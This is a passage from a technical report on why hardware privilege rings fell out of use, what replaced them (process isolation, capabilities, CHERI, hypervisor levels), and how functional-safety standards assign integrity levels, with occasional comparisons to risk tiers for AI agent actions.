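- A fifth mode between kernel and executive would have required new memory hardware, which they could not change.
- Separate shadow tables for the two virtual modes would have forced the processor to change address spaces on some mode changes, and the monitor would have had more tables to fill and keep up to date.
- A separate address space for the monitor would have freed a mode, but the processor would have had to switch address spaces every time it entered the monitor, which happened very often.

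They had little speed to spare. Their goal was for software in a virtual machine to run at least half as fast as on a real machine. In tests that mixed editing with transaction processing on a VAX 8800, it ran at 47 or 48 percent of normal speed, even with an experimental improvement to the monitor's page-table handling.

Ring compression weakened the boundary between executive and kernel mode. The designers could accept this because, as Karger and colleagues report, VMS already let every program in executive mode switch to kernel mode at any time. A hostile program in executive mode therefore gained no new powers. ULTRIX-32 was unaffected because it did not use executive mode. Hall and Robinson add that the boundaries between executive and supervisor and between supervisor and user mattered more to the security of VMS, and ring compression left both in place.

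On a real VAX, a program in executive mode that wrote to a kernel page by mistake would have caused a trap, but in the virtual machine the write succeeded. Karger and colleagues describe this as a loss of robustness, though Hall and Robinson had not seen it cause problems in either operating system. A boundary between levels of equivalent privilege can therefore help catch errors, even though it cannot stop an attacker.

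VMS therefore had three levels for security purposes. Karger and colleagues also say that no VAX operating system used all four modes for security. They worked for the company that made the VAX and its main operating systems, so they were in a good position to know.

### Systems that did use more levels

VMS and some other operating systems used more than two levels. VMS used its middle modes for services that needed some protection from users' programs. The software that organized files into records ran in executive mode, and the interpreter for typed commands ran in supervisor mode, where a faulty application could not overwrite it.

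Data General's Eclipse MV/8000, a 1980 minicomputer, had eight rings like Multics, and its operating system, AOS/VS, used several of them. The top three bits of an instruction's address gave its ring, so the processor changed rings automatically when a program called a routine in another region of memory. The kernel ran in ring 0, a layer that checked requests to the kernel ran in ring 3, and ordinary programs ran in ring 7. Some large products, such as database managers, used the rings in between.

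OS/2, IBM and Microsoft's operating system for personal computers, used three of the four x86 rings. The kernel and device drivers ran in ring 0, nearly all applications ran in ring 3, and application code that had to control devices directly ran in ring 2. x86 processors have a setting for the least privileged ring allowed to control devices this way. With it set to 2, code in ring 2 could operate a device but code in ring 3 could not. Paging, however, would not have distinguished ring 2 from the kernel.

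EMAS, a time-sharing system from Edinburgh, provides stronger evidence for the value of rings. Its version for the ICL 2900 computers had four layers. The innermost allocated memory and processors, the next supervised a single user's process, the third provided the file system, and the outermost supplied commands and compilers. Each layer could access the next layer inward only by calling its procedures. The developers found that rings added little overhead and made testing faster, and they could modify large parts of the system while people were using it. They doubted that rings would have helped IBM's OS/360, which had grown out of a simple division between user and supervisor.

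Experience with EMAS suggests that rings are useful when programmers have already built the system in layers, and that adding them to a system without layers achieves little. Rings could also make a system harder to port. The EMAS developers, for example, later prepared to move the system to IBM computers, whose processors had two states.

### Which causes mattered most

The VAX comes closest to a controlled comparison. VMS and ULTRIX-32 ran on the same processors, which had four modes, page tables that recognized all four, and instructions for moving between them. VMS used all four modes and ULTRIX-32 used two, so neither the memory hardware nor the time needed to switch modes can explain the difference. But Digital designed VMS for the VAX, whereas ULTRIX-32 belonged to the Unix family, which had to run on many machines. Dave Cutler worked on systems of both kinds, helping to lead the design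 of VMS at Digital and later leading the development of the two-level Windows NT at Microsoft.

The operating systems that used more than two levels were designed for specific hardware. Multics, VMS, AOS/VS and EMAS on the ICL 2900 were each designed for a line of computers that had the extra levels, and OS/2 began as a system for Intel processors. Portability is therefore the best-supported explanation of why two levels became the norm.

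Portability would have been a weaker obstacle if the middle levels had offered large benefits, since designers have often accepted extra work to use a processor feature that made their systems much faster or safer. There is little sign of such demand for the middle levels. On Multics, where neither portability nor page tables were an obstacle, most of the code that researchers moved out of the kernel needed no special ring. On VMS, one of the three boundaries between levels gave no protection against attack. Demand was probably weak partly because many of the programs that most needed separating were mutually suspicious, and a ranking could not protect each from the other.

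The overhead of crossing between rings looks less important than Schroeder and Saltzer expected. It helps explain why early kernels were so large, but even after Multics had hardware for fast crossings, few ordinary users seem to have used the middle rings. This evidence comes from one system with few installations, so fast crossings might still have mattered more on a computer that sold in the millions.

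Two-level systems were common long before Intel added paging to its x86 processors in 1985, so the x86 page-table bit could not have caused the general pattern. It did make the pattern hard to reverse, because a designer who wanted to use ring 1 for security on a modern x86 computer would first have to find another way to protect the kernel's memory from code running in that ring.

Intel has since tried to remove the middle rings from its processors. It proposed X86S, a simplified version of its architecture without rings 1 and 2, because modern operating systems do not use them. It later cancelled the plan, so those rings remain in the architecture, but a newer Intel mechanism called FRED (Flexible Return and Event Delivery) does not support them. FRED replaces the older way of handling interrupts and other events that the kernel must deal with. It always delivers events to ring 0, and it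 has two return instructions, one that goes back to ring 3 and one that stays in ring 0. An operating system that uses FRED therefore cannot enter or leave ring 1 or 2 through event delivery or return.

Schroeder and Saltzer, Wilkes, and the engineers at Digital each had reasons to doubt or give up a ring boundary, but none of them mentioned that the same operation can be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another. Wilkes came closest when he complained that a hierarchy did not match what programmers needed, but he was comparing ways to divide privileges. The decline of the middle rings is therefore not direct evidence that fixed risk tiers for actions fail when circumstances change. It is more relevant to schemes that rank agents by trust, where two agents may each need protection from the other, or an agent in a lower tier may be able to get one in a higher tier to act for it.

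## What took over the work of the middle rings

The Multics designers wanted the middle rings mainly to protect shared subsystems from their users, and to protect users from programs they did not trust. Both needs have grown since. A laptop's browser runs code from thousands of strangers, and dozens of programs may query a single database. Operating systems with a kernel/user split meet these needs mostly inside user mode, by separating programs without ranking them. Processor makers have also added new privilege levels, but below the kernel rather than between the kernel and applications.

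### Separate processes

Each process on a modern system has its own address space. The kernel controls the page tables that map a process's addresses to physical memory. As Tampere University's *Procedures for isolation and mediation* explains, a process can reach a piece of memory only if its page tables contain an entry for it. When the kernel switches processes, it saves the old process's registers and loads the new process's page tables.

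This arrangement handles mutual suspicion, which rings could not do. The proprietary compiler and the confidential database program from the Multics example can run as two processes under two user accounts. They exchange messages through the kernel, and neither can read the other's memory. A request to another process is slower than a call to a Multics subsystem, though, because the kernel usually has to deliver a message and switch page tables.

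Untrusted programs also get their own processes. Google's Chrome browser runs web page code in processes that cannot open the user's files, and a more trusted browser process decides which of their requests to carry out.

Some processors can also divide up the memory of a single process. Intel's memory protection keys label each page with one of 16 numbers, and a register determines which pages the running code may read or write, based on their numbers. The numbers aren't ranked, so a program can give one library access to its encryption keys and deny it to the rest. But ordinary user code can change that register. Unless something else prevents this, every part of the process has the same privilege, and the protection keys catch mistakes but don't contain an attacker.

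### One Linux process and its checks

Suppose a web server on a Linux machine tries to open notes.txt in the home directory of a user called Ana, who has left the file readable by everyone. The server makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and the kernel checks it in several ways.

The first check is the server's seccomp filter, a short program that the server installed at startup to limit its own later system calls. The filter receives the number of the system call and the raw values of its arguments. It can refuse calls that a web server never needs, such as loading code into the kernel, but it has to allow the call that opens files. It cannot restrict which files are opened, because the argument is only the memory address of the file's name and the filter cannot read what is stored there. A filter on the call that deletes files has the same limit, and a risk tier based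 only on a tool's name has a similar one.

Next the kernel compares the server's user account with the permissions on Ana's file and on the directories leading to it. Linux stores separate permissions for each file's owner, its group and everyone else. Many systems also support access lists that name particular users. The server's account falls into the "everyone else" category, which Ana has allowed to read the file.

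The next check is mandatory access control, which enforces a policy that the administrator sets and file owners cannot override. On many Linux machines this is SELinux, which the US National Security Agency originally developed. SELinux labels processes and files, and its policy lists what processes with one label may do to files with another. If the policy lets web servers read web pages but has no rule letting them read home directories, the kernel refuses the request despite Ana's permissions.

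Even if SELinux had allowed the request, the server could have blocked it by restricting its own access beforehand. Since 2021, a Linux feature called Landlock has let an ordinary program give up access to everything outside chosen directories. A server confined to the website's directory could not open Ana's notes.

Apart from the seccomp filter, these checks depend on the particular subject, object and operation. A mail server on the same machine may read Ana's mailbox but not the website's private key, while the web server may read the key but not the mailbox. No pair of ring numbers can produce that result, because each ring has all the privileges of the rings outside it.

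User mode still has rankings. SELinux can enforce secrecy levels, like those of military documents, alongside its other rules. Since Windows Vista, Windows has ranked processes as low, medium, high or system. Microsoft calls these integrity levels, but they are unrelated to the ones in safety engineering. By default, a process cannot write to an object that ranks above it. Even when the ranking allows a write, the object's access list must permit it too. Browsers use the low levels to confine web pages.

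### Capability systems

None of this stops an ordinary program from using all the rights of the person who runs it. If Ana uses a converter on one photograph, the converter can usually delete all her other files. Tampere University calls this ambient authority and contrasts it with capability-based systems.

*Capability-Based Computer Systems* (Levy, 1984) defines a capability as a token, ticket or key that permits its holder to use an object. It contains an identifier for the object and a list of permitted operations. In Lampson's access matrix, an access list stores a column, which records who may use one object, and a program's capabilities store a row, which records what that program may use. Ana could give the converter one capability to read the photograph and another to write the result, and it could not even name her other files. Watson (2024), who leads CHERI, a current capability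 project at Cambridge, adds a principle of intentional use, which requires a program with several privileges to choose explicitly which one to exercise.

Programs must not be able to forge capabilities. The Cambridge CAP computer, planned from 1970 and in use by 1976, kept capabilities and ordinary data in separate memory segments, and ordinary instructions could not write to the capability segments. In *The Cambridge CAP Computer and Its Operating System*, Wilkes and Needham (1979) compare the design to gun control: a conventional processor lets only trusted people load the gun, whereas CAP let anyone load it but guarded the ammunition.

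CAP also had a form of gate, called an enter capability, which let its holder call a protected procedure only at its fixed starting point. During the call, the machine replaced the caller's capabilities with the procedure's own, plus any that the caller had passed as arguments. Apart from a few global capabilities that every program shared, neither side could use the other's capabilities unless they had been handed over, so two mutually suspicious programs could work together within one process.

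*The Cambridge CAP Computer and its protection system* (Needham and Walker, 1977) gives the example of a file directory. A user has a capability to store, retrieve and remove entries in the directory, and wants another program to look up files there. The user runs an instruction called REFINE to copy the capability without the permissions to store and remove, then passes the copy to the program. The program can then find files but cannot damage the directory.

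CAP also needed no equivalent of the effective ring, which Multics used to check a caller's addresses. Wilkes and Needham explain that a program could pass on only a capability it already held.

### How CAP fared

Levy judged CAP a success as a research machine and as a working computer for its users at Cambridge, but its protection was slow. Finding one word in memory for a user's process took four extra memory references, unless a 64-entry cache already held the result. Creating a protected procedure for every object also took so much time and space that the operating system often used a substitute that needed less of both.

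Fine-grained protection did not guarantee that programs got only the privileges they needed. A 1978 audit by D. J. Cook found a good deal of excess privilege. One source was the module that kept track of stored objects. Programmers had gradually added functions to it without separating the privileges for each. By the time the designers understood this, the programs that relied on the module worked, and there was little incentive to change them. The access token in the PocketOS incident was much like a capability, in that whoever held it could use it, but it also gave far more access than the task required.

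Capabilities were also hard to take back. A CAP user could keep a capability in the filing system, and the machine had no central record of the copies, so the original owner could not cancel them. With an access list, the owner only has to delete an entry.

CAP's designers avoided a hierarchy of protection but built a hierarchy of control, in which any process could run others beneath it. Only two levels came into use. *The Cambridge CAP Computer*, Levy's chapter on the machine, suggests that the designers had probably overemphasized this feature. Wilkes and Needham describe two problems. When an interrupt stopped a lower process, the machine saved its registers where the process above could read them, so if the lower process was inside a protected procedure, the procedure's secrets could leak. Lower processes also had no efficient way to use the main filing system. The designers considered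 putting users' programs under an intermediate coordinator, but found that this would only add trusted software and lengthen the route to system services. They found no good use for a middle level, even though their machine did not have Intel's page tables or need to be portable.

### What CHERI has revived

Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) around 2010. It applies capabilities to ordinary pointers, the memory addresses that programs store and pass around. Semiconductor Engineering's *Capabilities In CAP, CHERI, And Morello* notes that CAP needed its own compilers and operating system as well as new hardware, while CHERI extends existing processors and software. Portability is therefore less of an obstacle for CHERI than it was for rings.

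In a talk reported in *CHERI with a Linux on top* (Edge, 2025), Carl Shaw of the processor company Codasip said early capability machines were slow because they had to look up each access in a table. CHERI avoids the lookup by storing the limits and permissions with the address. According to *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), this doubles a 64-bit pointer to 128 bits, and the hardware checks the pointer on every memory access. A separate tag bit marks the pointer as genuine. A program can make a new capability only from a valid one, and the new one can never have greater rights.

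Suppose a program has a capability for 4,096 bytes of memory and must let a library read a 100-byte array inside it. The program derives a read-only capability for those 100 bytes and passes it to the library. If the library tries to read the 101st byte, the processor traps, and pointer arithmetic cannot extend the capability's bounds. CHERI can also seal a capability so that a program can hold it but not use it directly. *PICASSO* (2026) describes sealing as mainly a way to protect transfers of control between isolated compartments, which is the job gates did in Multics.

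Shaw put the slowdown on Codasip's own CHERI processor at less than 5 percent. Porting the KDE desktop software required changing only 0.02 percent of its code. Operating system kernels are harder to adapt. By August 2025 Shaw's colleagues were running a version of Linux in which every pointer was a capability, but they had not yet confined kernel modules, which need extensive access to the rest of the kernel. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) also found that secure compartments remain difficult to build on current CHERI systems.

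Few products use CHERI so far. *CHERI Adoption* (2026), by the CHERI Alliance, which promotes the technology, reports that most activity is in evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced the first chip with a version of CHERI for small devices. The CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge is still helping to standardize CHERI for RISC-V, an open processor design. Wilkes's verdict that fine-grained protection was a blind alley now looks too pessimistic about speed, but commercial adoption is still too limited to refute it.

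### A new level under the kernel

For a few years, ring 1 on x86 processors had an important use. In the early 2000s, companies increasingly wanted to run several operating systems on one computer. As on the VAX, the virtual-machine monitor, or hypervisor, needed the most privileged level and had to move each guest's kernel out of it. On 32-bit x86 processors, the hypervisors Xen and VMware put the guest kernel in ring 1 and left its applications in ring 3.

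Paging protected the guest kernel from its applications, but it could not protect Xen from the guest kernel because it does not distinguish ring 1 from ring 0. Xen used segment limits for that. It occupied the top of every address space and made the guest's segments end just below, so the processor trapped if the guest kernel tried to use an address in Xen's area.

64-bit mode dropped most segment limits, which removed this second barrier. Nakajima, Mallick and colleagues state in *X86-64 XenLinux* that the architecture offered no way to protect Xen from untrusted code in rings 1 and 2. They moved the guest kernel to ring 3 alongside its applications and gave each application two sets of page tables, one for its own use and one for when the guest kernel was running.

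This made every system call longer. The application's call first entered Xen, which switched page tables and passed the call to the guest kernel. When the kernel finished, it had to call Xen again to switch the tables back. Each switch also emptied the processor's cache of recent address translations. Nakajima and colleagues tried a method that emptied the cache only on the way back to the application. It improved results on a set of small system tests, but not the time to compile a Linux kernel.

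By then, Intel and AMD had begun to solve the problem in hardware with the extensions VT-x (2005) and AMD-V (2006). These give the processor a host mode for the hypervisor and a guest mode for virtual machines, each with its own rings 0 to 3. A guest kernel runs in ring 0 of guest mode and handles its applications' system calls directly. When the guest does something the hypervisor is set to intercept, the processor saves the guest's state and switches to host mode.

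Later processors added a second set of page tables. The guest's tables translate an application's address into what the guest treats as a physical address, and the hypervisor's tables translate that into a real physical address. A guest kernel cannot reach memory that the hypervisor's tables leave out, whatever it writes in its own tables. Paging had never provided this kind of support for ring 1.

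Host mode has its own ring 3, where a hypervisor can run ordinary programs that imitate disks or network cards. Such a program and a guest kernel can each do things the other cannot, so the levels cannot be ranked in a single order of privilege, even though programmers sometimes call host mode "ring −1".

### Levels for firmware and confidential machines

Arm's 64-bit processors have up to four exception levels, numbered in the opposite direction from rings. Applications run at EL0, the operating system kernel at EL1, a hypervisor at EL2 and the device's most trusted firmware at EL3. Processor designers can leave out EL2 and EL3. Software uses separate instructions to call the kernel, the hypervisor and the firmware.

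Many Arm processors also have TrustZone, which divides the machine into a normal world and a secure world with its own small operating system. A kernel in the secure world can read the normal world's memory, but even a hypervisor in the normal world cannot read the secure world's. A newer Arm design adds a third world called Realm for virtual machines that need protection from their host. Neither Realm nor the secure world can read the other's memory, and only the firmware at EL3 can access all memory. Arm thus kept a strict order of privilege within each world but did not rank Realm and the secure world against each other.

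Cloud customers have a similar reason to distrust the hypervisor, which belongs to the cloud company. A confidential virtual machine keeps its memory encrypted and inaccessible to the hypervisor, but this leaves some services without a safe place to run. For example, a virtual security chip stores keys that the guest kernel should not be able to steal. The hypervisor would normally provide this chip, but here it is not trusted either.

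AMD's SEV-SNP technology creates four ranked levels inside the virtual machine, VMPL0 to VMPL3. For each page of memory, the processor records what each level may do, and a level can change these permissions only for less privileged levels. The virtual security chip can run at VMPL0 and the guest's operating system at a less privileged level with its own kernel and user modes. Intel's equivalent, TDX, lets a small supervisor inside the confidential machine run up to three virtual machines beneath it. Both are close to what the Multics designers had in mind for protected subsystems, and AMD's levels are also strictly ordered, like rings.

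### Whether separate owners explain which levels last

These examples suggest that hardware levels persist when a different party owns the software on each side and the two sides communicate through a narrow interface. The table compares this rule with what happened.

| Boundary | Separate owners? | Narrow interface? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and applications | Usually | No | Nearly universal |
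| Hypervisor and guest kernel, with VT-x or AMD-V | Yes, in a cloud | Fairly | Standard on servers |
| Arm firmware and kernel | Often | Yes | Standard on phones |
| Kernel and device drivers | Often | No | Most drivers run in the kernel |
| VMS kernel and executive modes | No | No | No protection against attack |
| Xen and guest kernel in ring 1 | Yes | Fairly | Abandoned in 64-bit mode |
| Windows kernel and secure kernel | No | Fairly | In use since 2015 |

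The boundary between kernel and applications has lasted longest, even though its interface is wide. Linux has more than 300 system calls, some of which accept hundreds of different commands. A narrow interface makes a boundary easier to defend, but a boundary can evidently last without one.

Xen's use of ring 1 met both conditions, but it ended because 64-bit processors no longer enforced the boundary in memory. The owners still needed separation and moved to hardware that could provide it.

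The secure kernel is a small second kernel that Windows can use to guard login secrets. A hypervisor keeps the main kernel out of the secure kernel's memory. Microsoft supplies the hypervisor and both kernels, so separate ownership cannot be the reason for the boundary. Its engineers assume that attackers will sometimes take over the main kernel, and they want the secrets to stay protected when that happens. Separate ownership also has trouble explaining VMS, whose supervisor and executive modes lasted for decades although Digital supplied the software in both. Existing programs depended on those modes, and compatibility can preserve a level whatever its original purpose.

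Distrust therefore explains which levels last better than ownership does. A level tends to last if someone needs the software on one side to stay safe when the software on the other is hostile or compromised, and if the hardware can enforce the separation. This pattern comes from a few cases whose outcomes were already known, so it is a weak basis for prediction. It fits a boundary between two agents that work for different companies much better than one between reading a file and deleting it, because the same agent may do both for the same user.

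## How functional safety assigns integrity levels

Protection rings rank running code by privilege, whereas functional safety engineers rank the jobs that protective equipment must do. They assign each rank only after studying the plant or vehicle where the equipment will work. Rausand, following the standard IEC 61508, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. This includes an automatic pressure shutdown but not a thick wall around a boiler, because the wall protects people without having to do anything.

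The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508 for electrical, electronic and programmable protective systems in any industry. Some industries have their own standards based on it, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 62061 for machinery.

### From a hazard to a SIL

Redmill's *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* describes how engineers assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to a safety function. They start with the equipment and its ordinary controls, without any added protection. They list the hazards, estimate how often each would cause harm and how serious the harm would be, and compare the resulting risk with what the owner and regulator will tolerate. If the risk is too high, they can redesign the equipment and repeat the analysis, or add a safety function to reduce the risk to a tolerable level. The size of the reduction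 needed determines the function's SIL.

Take a chemical reactor whose pressure climbs dangerously about once every two years, despite its normal controls. Without protection, the vessel would burst each time. The owner will tolerate one burst in 1,000 years. The shutdown function may therefore fail only rarely when the plant needs it, and the permitted probability is the tolerable rate of accidents divided by the rate of demands, a calculation given in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*:

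permitted probability of failure = 0.001 per year ÷ 0.5 per year = 0.002

The function has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, the inverse of 0.002, so it is SIL 2. The table combines the bands that Redmill reproduces from the standard with the risk-reduction factors in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024).

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous use |
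|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The first two columns of figures apply to functions that the plant needs no more than once a year. The last column gives dangerous failures per hour for functions that the plant needs often or all the time, such as a control that keeps a machine below a safe speed. Redmill explains that the two scales differ by a factor of 10,000 because the committee treated a year as roughly 10,000 hours.

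The level also determines how carefully engineers must develop the function. They can measure how quickly hardware wears out, but software faults are design mistakes present from the start, and they have no published failure rates. The standard therefore recommends methods for specifying, writing and testing software at each SIL, with more demanding methods at higher levels.

### Why a pump cannot be SIL 3

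The required SIL can change even when the sensor and valve stay the same. If the reactor's owner installed them at a second plant where the pressure climbs only once in 20 years, the permitted probability of failure would rise to 0.02, and the function would need only SIL 1. If the first plant stood next to a school and the owner would tolerate only one burst in 10,000 years, the permitted probability would fall to 0.0002, which is SIL 3.

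Redmill therefore objects to phrases such as "a SIL 3 pump". The level is a requirement on a safety function in a stated use, and a supplier who does not know the use cannot know the requirement. A component can, however, have a claimed capability. In the engineers' mailing list discussion *What do we know about software reliability?*, one participant explains that an item with "systematic capability" 3 is suitable for a SIL 3 function, while an item with capability 2 is not. The claim depends on which methods the developers used. Standards writers have had trouble keeping the requirement and the capability separate. The machinery standard used to give each subsystem a "SIL claim limit", and IEC (2026) lists a change to "maximum SIL" among the revisions. A delete tool supplied with a fixed risk tier has much the same problem as the pump, because the supplier may not know how it will be used.

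A correct SIL can still leave out a dangerous failure or an important property of the system. Redmill gives the example of a system that smothers fires with gas. A SIL for failing to release the gas during a fire does not cover releasing it into a crowded room when there is no fire. That second failure would endanger everyone inside and needs its own analysis. Redmill also describes an air traffic control system that crashed during a routine test after a momentary loss of power. It took about an hour to restart, leaving controllers with only an old radio system. The important property there was how fast the system could recover, which a SIL does not measure.

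Levels also go out of date. Fearnley, in *Where are your SIL assessments now?*, asks whether companies' old assessments are still valid, since many were made early on with simple risk matrices. If demands on the reactor's shutdown become more frequent, its SIL may be too low even though the equipment hasn't changed.

### How car makers grade a malfunction

In 1994 a British motor industry group, MISRA, published guidelines that graded a failure only by how well the people in the car could control the vehicle afterwards. As Redmill reports, an uncontrollable vehicle meant level 4 and a mere nuisance meant level 0. ISO 26262 kept controllability and added two other factors, so a hazard now has three scores:

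- Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very rare driving situations) to E4 (situations that make up more than 10 percent of driving time). E2 means less than 1 percent and E3 means 1 to 10 percent.
- Controllability runs from C1 (at least 99 percent of drivers could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90 percent could).

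The scores lead to an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, or to QM (quality management), which means that the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough. For the most severe harm, S3, the levels are:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | ASIL A |
| E2 | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B |
| E3 | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C |
| E4 | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |

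Each step down in severity lowers the result by one level. The table reduces to a sum of the three numbers, where a total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D and anything lower gives QM. The scores do not include the probability of the malfunction itself, because the level is meant to limit that probability.

A fault could make a car brake one rear wheel without a command. On a dry road the car pulls to one side, and nearly every driver can keep control. A crash at speed could still be fatal, so severity is S3, exposure is E4 and controllability is C1, which gives ASIL B. On ice the car spins and few drivers can recover, so severity is S3 and controllability is C3. If the manufacturer sells the car where icy roads make up less than 1 percent of driving, exposure is E2, which also gives ASIL B. If they make up more than 10 percent, exposure is E4, which gives ASIL D. The manufacturer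 has to design for the highest level it finds, so the same braking software needs ASIL B in the first market and ASIL D in the second.

This method accounts for context only as a forecast. The exposure score is the share of driving time that a whole fleet spends in a given condition, such as on icy roads, so the integrity level stays the same when a particular road is dry. That is acceptable for brakes, because the manufacturer has to build them before anyone knows the weather, and brakes good enough for ice do no harm on a dry road. But a high tier on a tool call interrupts the user even when the call is harmless.

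Engineers can also distort the exposure score by dividing situations too finely. "Icy road" might be E3, but "icy road, at night, on a bend, with oncoming traffic" might be E1. An engineer who analyzed only narrow situations could lower every exposure score without making the car safer. ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to avoid this.

### Parts designed before the car exists

Chip makers often develop a part before they know which cars will use it. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. Its developers write down assumptions about the future car and design the part to fit them. The maker of a brake-pressure sensor, for example, might assume that the sensor's signal will serve an ASIL C function, that the car's controller will check the signal every 10 milliseconds, and that the controller can put the brakes into a safe state within another 50 milliseconds.

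The company that builds the sensor into a car must check each assumption, because the sensor maker's work is useful only as far as the assumptions hold. If the car's controller checks the signal only every 100 milliseconds, the company has to change the controller, have the sensor redesigned or show that the difference does no harm.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows the danger of skipping this check. The rocket reused navigation software from Ariane 4, which had flown successfully. Ariane 5 gained sideways speed faster, so a number became too large for the space reserved for it, and the guidance system shut down. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, cite the accident to show that a small change in how people use software can have catastrophic effects.

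ISO 26262 also lets engineers divide a demanding requirement between independent parts, a method called ASIL decomposition. If two parts can each prevent a hazard independently, an ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one C and one A. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels of the two parts always add up to the original level. Each part's label keeps the original level in brackets, as in B(D), because the target for random hardware failures still applies to the whole function.

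Everything depends on the word "independent". Two channels that share a power supply can fail together, and so can two programs written from the same faulty specification. Engineers have to search for such common causes before they may claim the lower levels. Redmill was once told that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", although IEC 61508 had no such rule at the time. (The 2010 edition allows a limited version, with conditions on independence.)

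In the best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different people write programs from one set of requirements. Daniels and Tudor recount that the programs were individually very reliable, but more than one of them failed on the same test substantially more often than expected. Les Hatton later calculated from the same data that a majority vote among three versions would still have been five to nine times as reliable as a single version, a much smaller gain than independence would have predicted.

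### How much control the software has

The US Department of Defense uses another method in its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012). For hardware, the standard combines the severity of an accident with its probability. Engineers usually cannot estimate that probability for software, so they combine severity with the amount of control the software has. This gives a software criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

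| Control by the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, with no chance for anything else to intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Acts alone, but independent safeguards have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Issues commands that someone or something else must complete | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Supplies information that people use in decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
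| Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For index 1, developers must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out thorough safety tests. For index 2 they may omit the code analysis, and for index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety tests. If the developers leave out part of the work for index 1, the program manager has to treat the software as a high risk and decide whether to accept it.

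This standard is the closest of the three to the tiers for agent actions, because its ratings depend partly on whether a person can intervene before the software causes harm. When the possible accident is catastrophic, requiring an operator to complete the command only moves the index from 1 to 2, and the developers must still do most of the analysis. The lighter requirement assumes that the operator can recognize a bad command, which the developer in the Windows junctions incident might not have been able to do.

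### Whether higher levels mean fewer failures

Much of the dispute over integrity levels concerns software. The standards assume that more rigorous development leads to fewer dangerous failures, but there is little direct evidence of how much difference each level makes. Redmill accepted that good processes increase confidence, but denied that they necessarily achieve the level's failure rate or that anyone could usually prove it if they did.

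McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, looked for evidence that risk varies with integrity level. He concluded that the assumption "seems questionable", but conceded that his assessment was not conclusive. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) quote this conclusion in *Software safety*. Also in 2001, McDermid and David Pumfrey argued that developers should rely more on evidence about the finished software. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, worked out what this would involve. For example, if a late output could cause an accident, the developers would analyze the longest time the code could take to run. This analysis would be direct evidence about the product, and proof that the staff were competent would only support it.

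Testing cannot show that a system meets the higher integrity levels. According to Habli and colleagues, the lowest failure rate that testers can generally demonstrate before release is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ per hour, but even SIL 1 requires a rate below 10⁻⁵ in continuous use. An annex to IEC 61508 that Daniels and Tudor reproduce calls for 4.6 billion hours without failure to support a SIL 4 claim with 99 percent confidence, which would take one machine more than 500,000 years.

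Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, went further and called for engineers to abandon SILs. He cited Andy German and Gavin Mooney's analysis of aircraft software written to the two highest levels of the aviation standard DO-178B. Programs in C had between one defect in 6 lines and one in 60, while those in SPARK, a language designed for checking, had one in 250. About 1 percent of the defects had implications for safety. The two levels did not differ significantly. Thomas added that methods that reduce defects also save money, so developers should use them at every level.

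The finding raises doubts about the standards, but it compares only the top two levels, whose required methods are similar, so it does not show that the lowest level is as good as the highest. Many defects in the code also never cause a failure in flight, because they don't affect what the aircraft does.

Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, tried to calculate the missing link. He used a formula for the worst failure rate to expect from software after a period of testing:

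failure rate ≤ N ÷ (e × T)

N is the number of dangerous faults remaining, T is the length of the test in hours and e is about 2.718. The formula assumes the software runs under unchanging conditions and developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. With 10,000 hours of testing, the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour requires N to be at most 0.27, so there must be roughly a 73 percent chance that no dangerous fault remains.

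Bishop applied this to a real 200,000-line program written under a process that complied with SIL 1. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and the trend suggested that one or two dangerous faults remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula gave an average of at least 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. That run was far too short to show whether the program met SIL 1, and it gave no sign that the process had achieved that level. The system was still safe enough for its purpose because other safeguards limited the consequences of a failure.

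A list of methods that is the same for programs of any length cannot guarantee a particular failure rate, because longer programs tend to have more faults. The same methods that leave 3 faults in 1,000 lines may leave 3,000 in a million.

### The evidence from years of service

Defenders of the standards reply that nobody should read the software methods as a guarantee of a failure rate. The mailing list participant mentioned above says that IEC 61508 deliberately assigns no probability to design faults and uses the capability grades as a workaround. The reply is fair, but it weakens the connection between the level and the risk reduction that the engineers calculated at the start.

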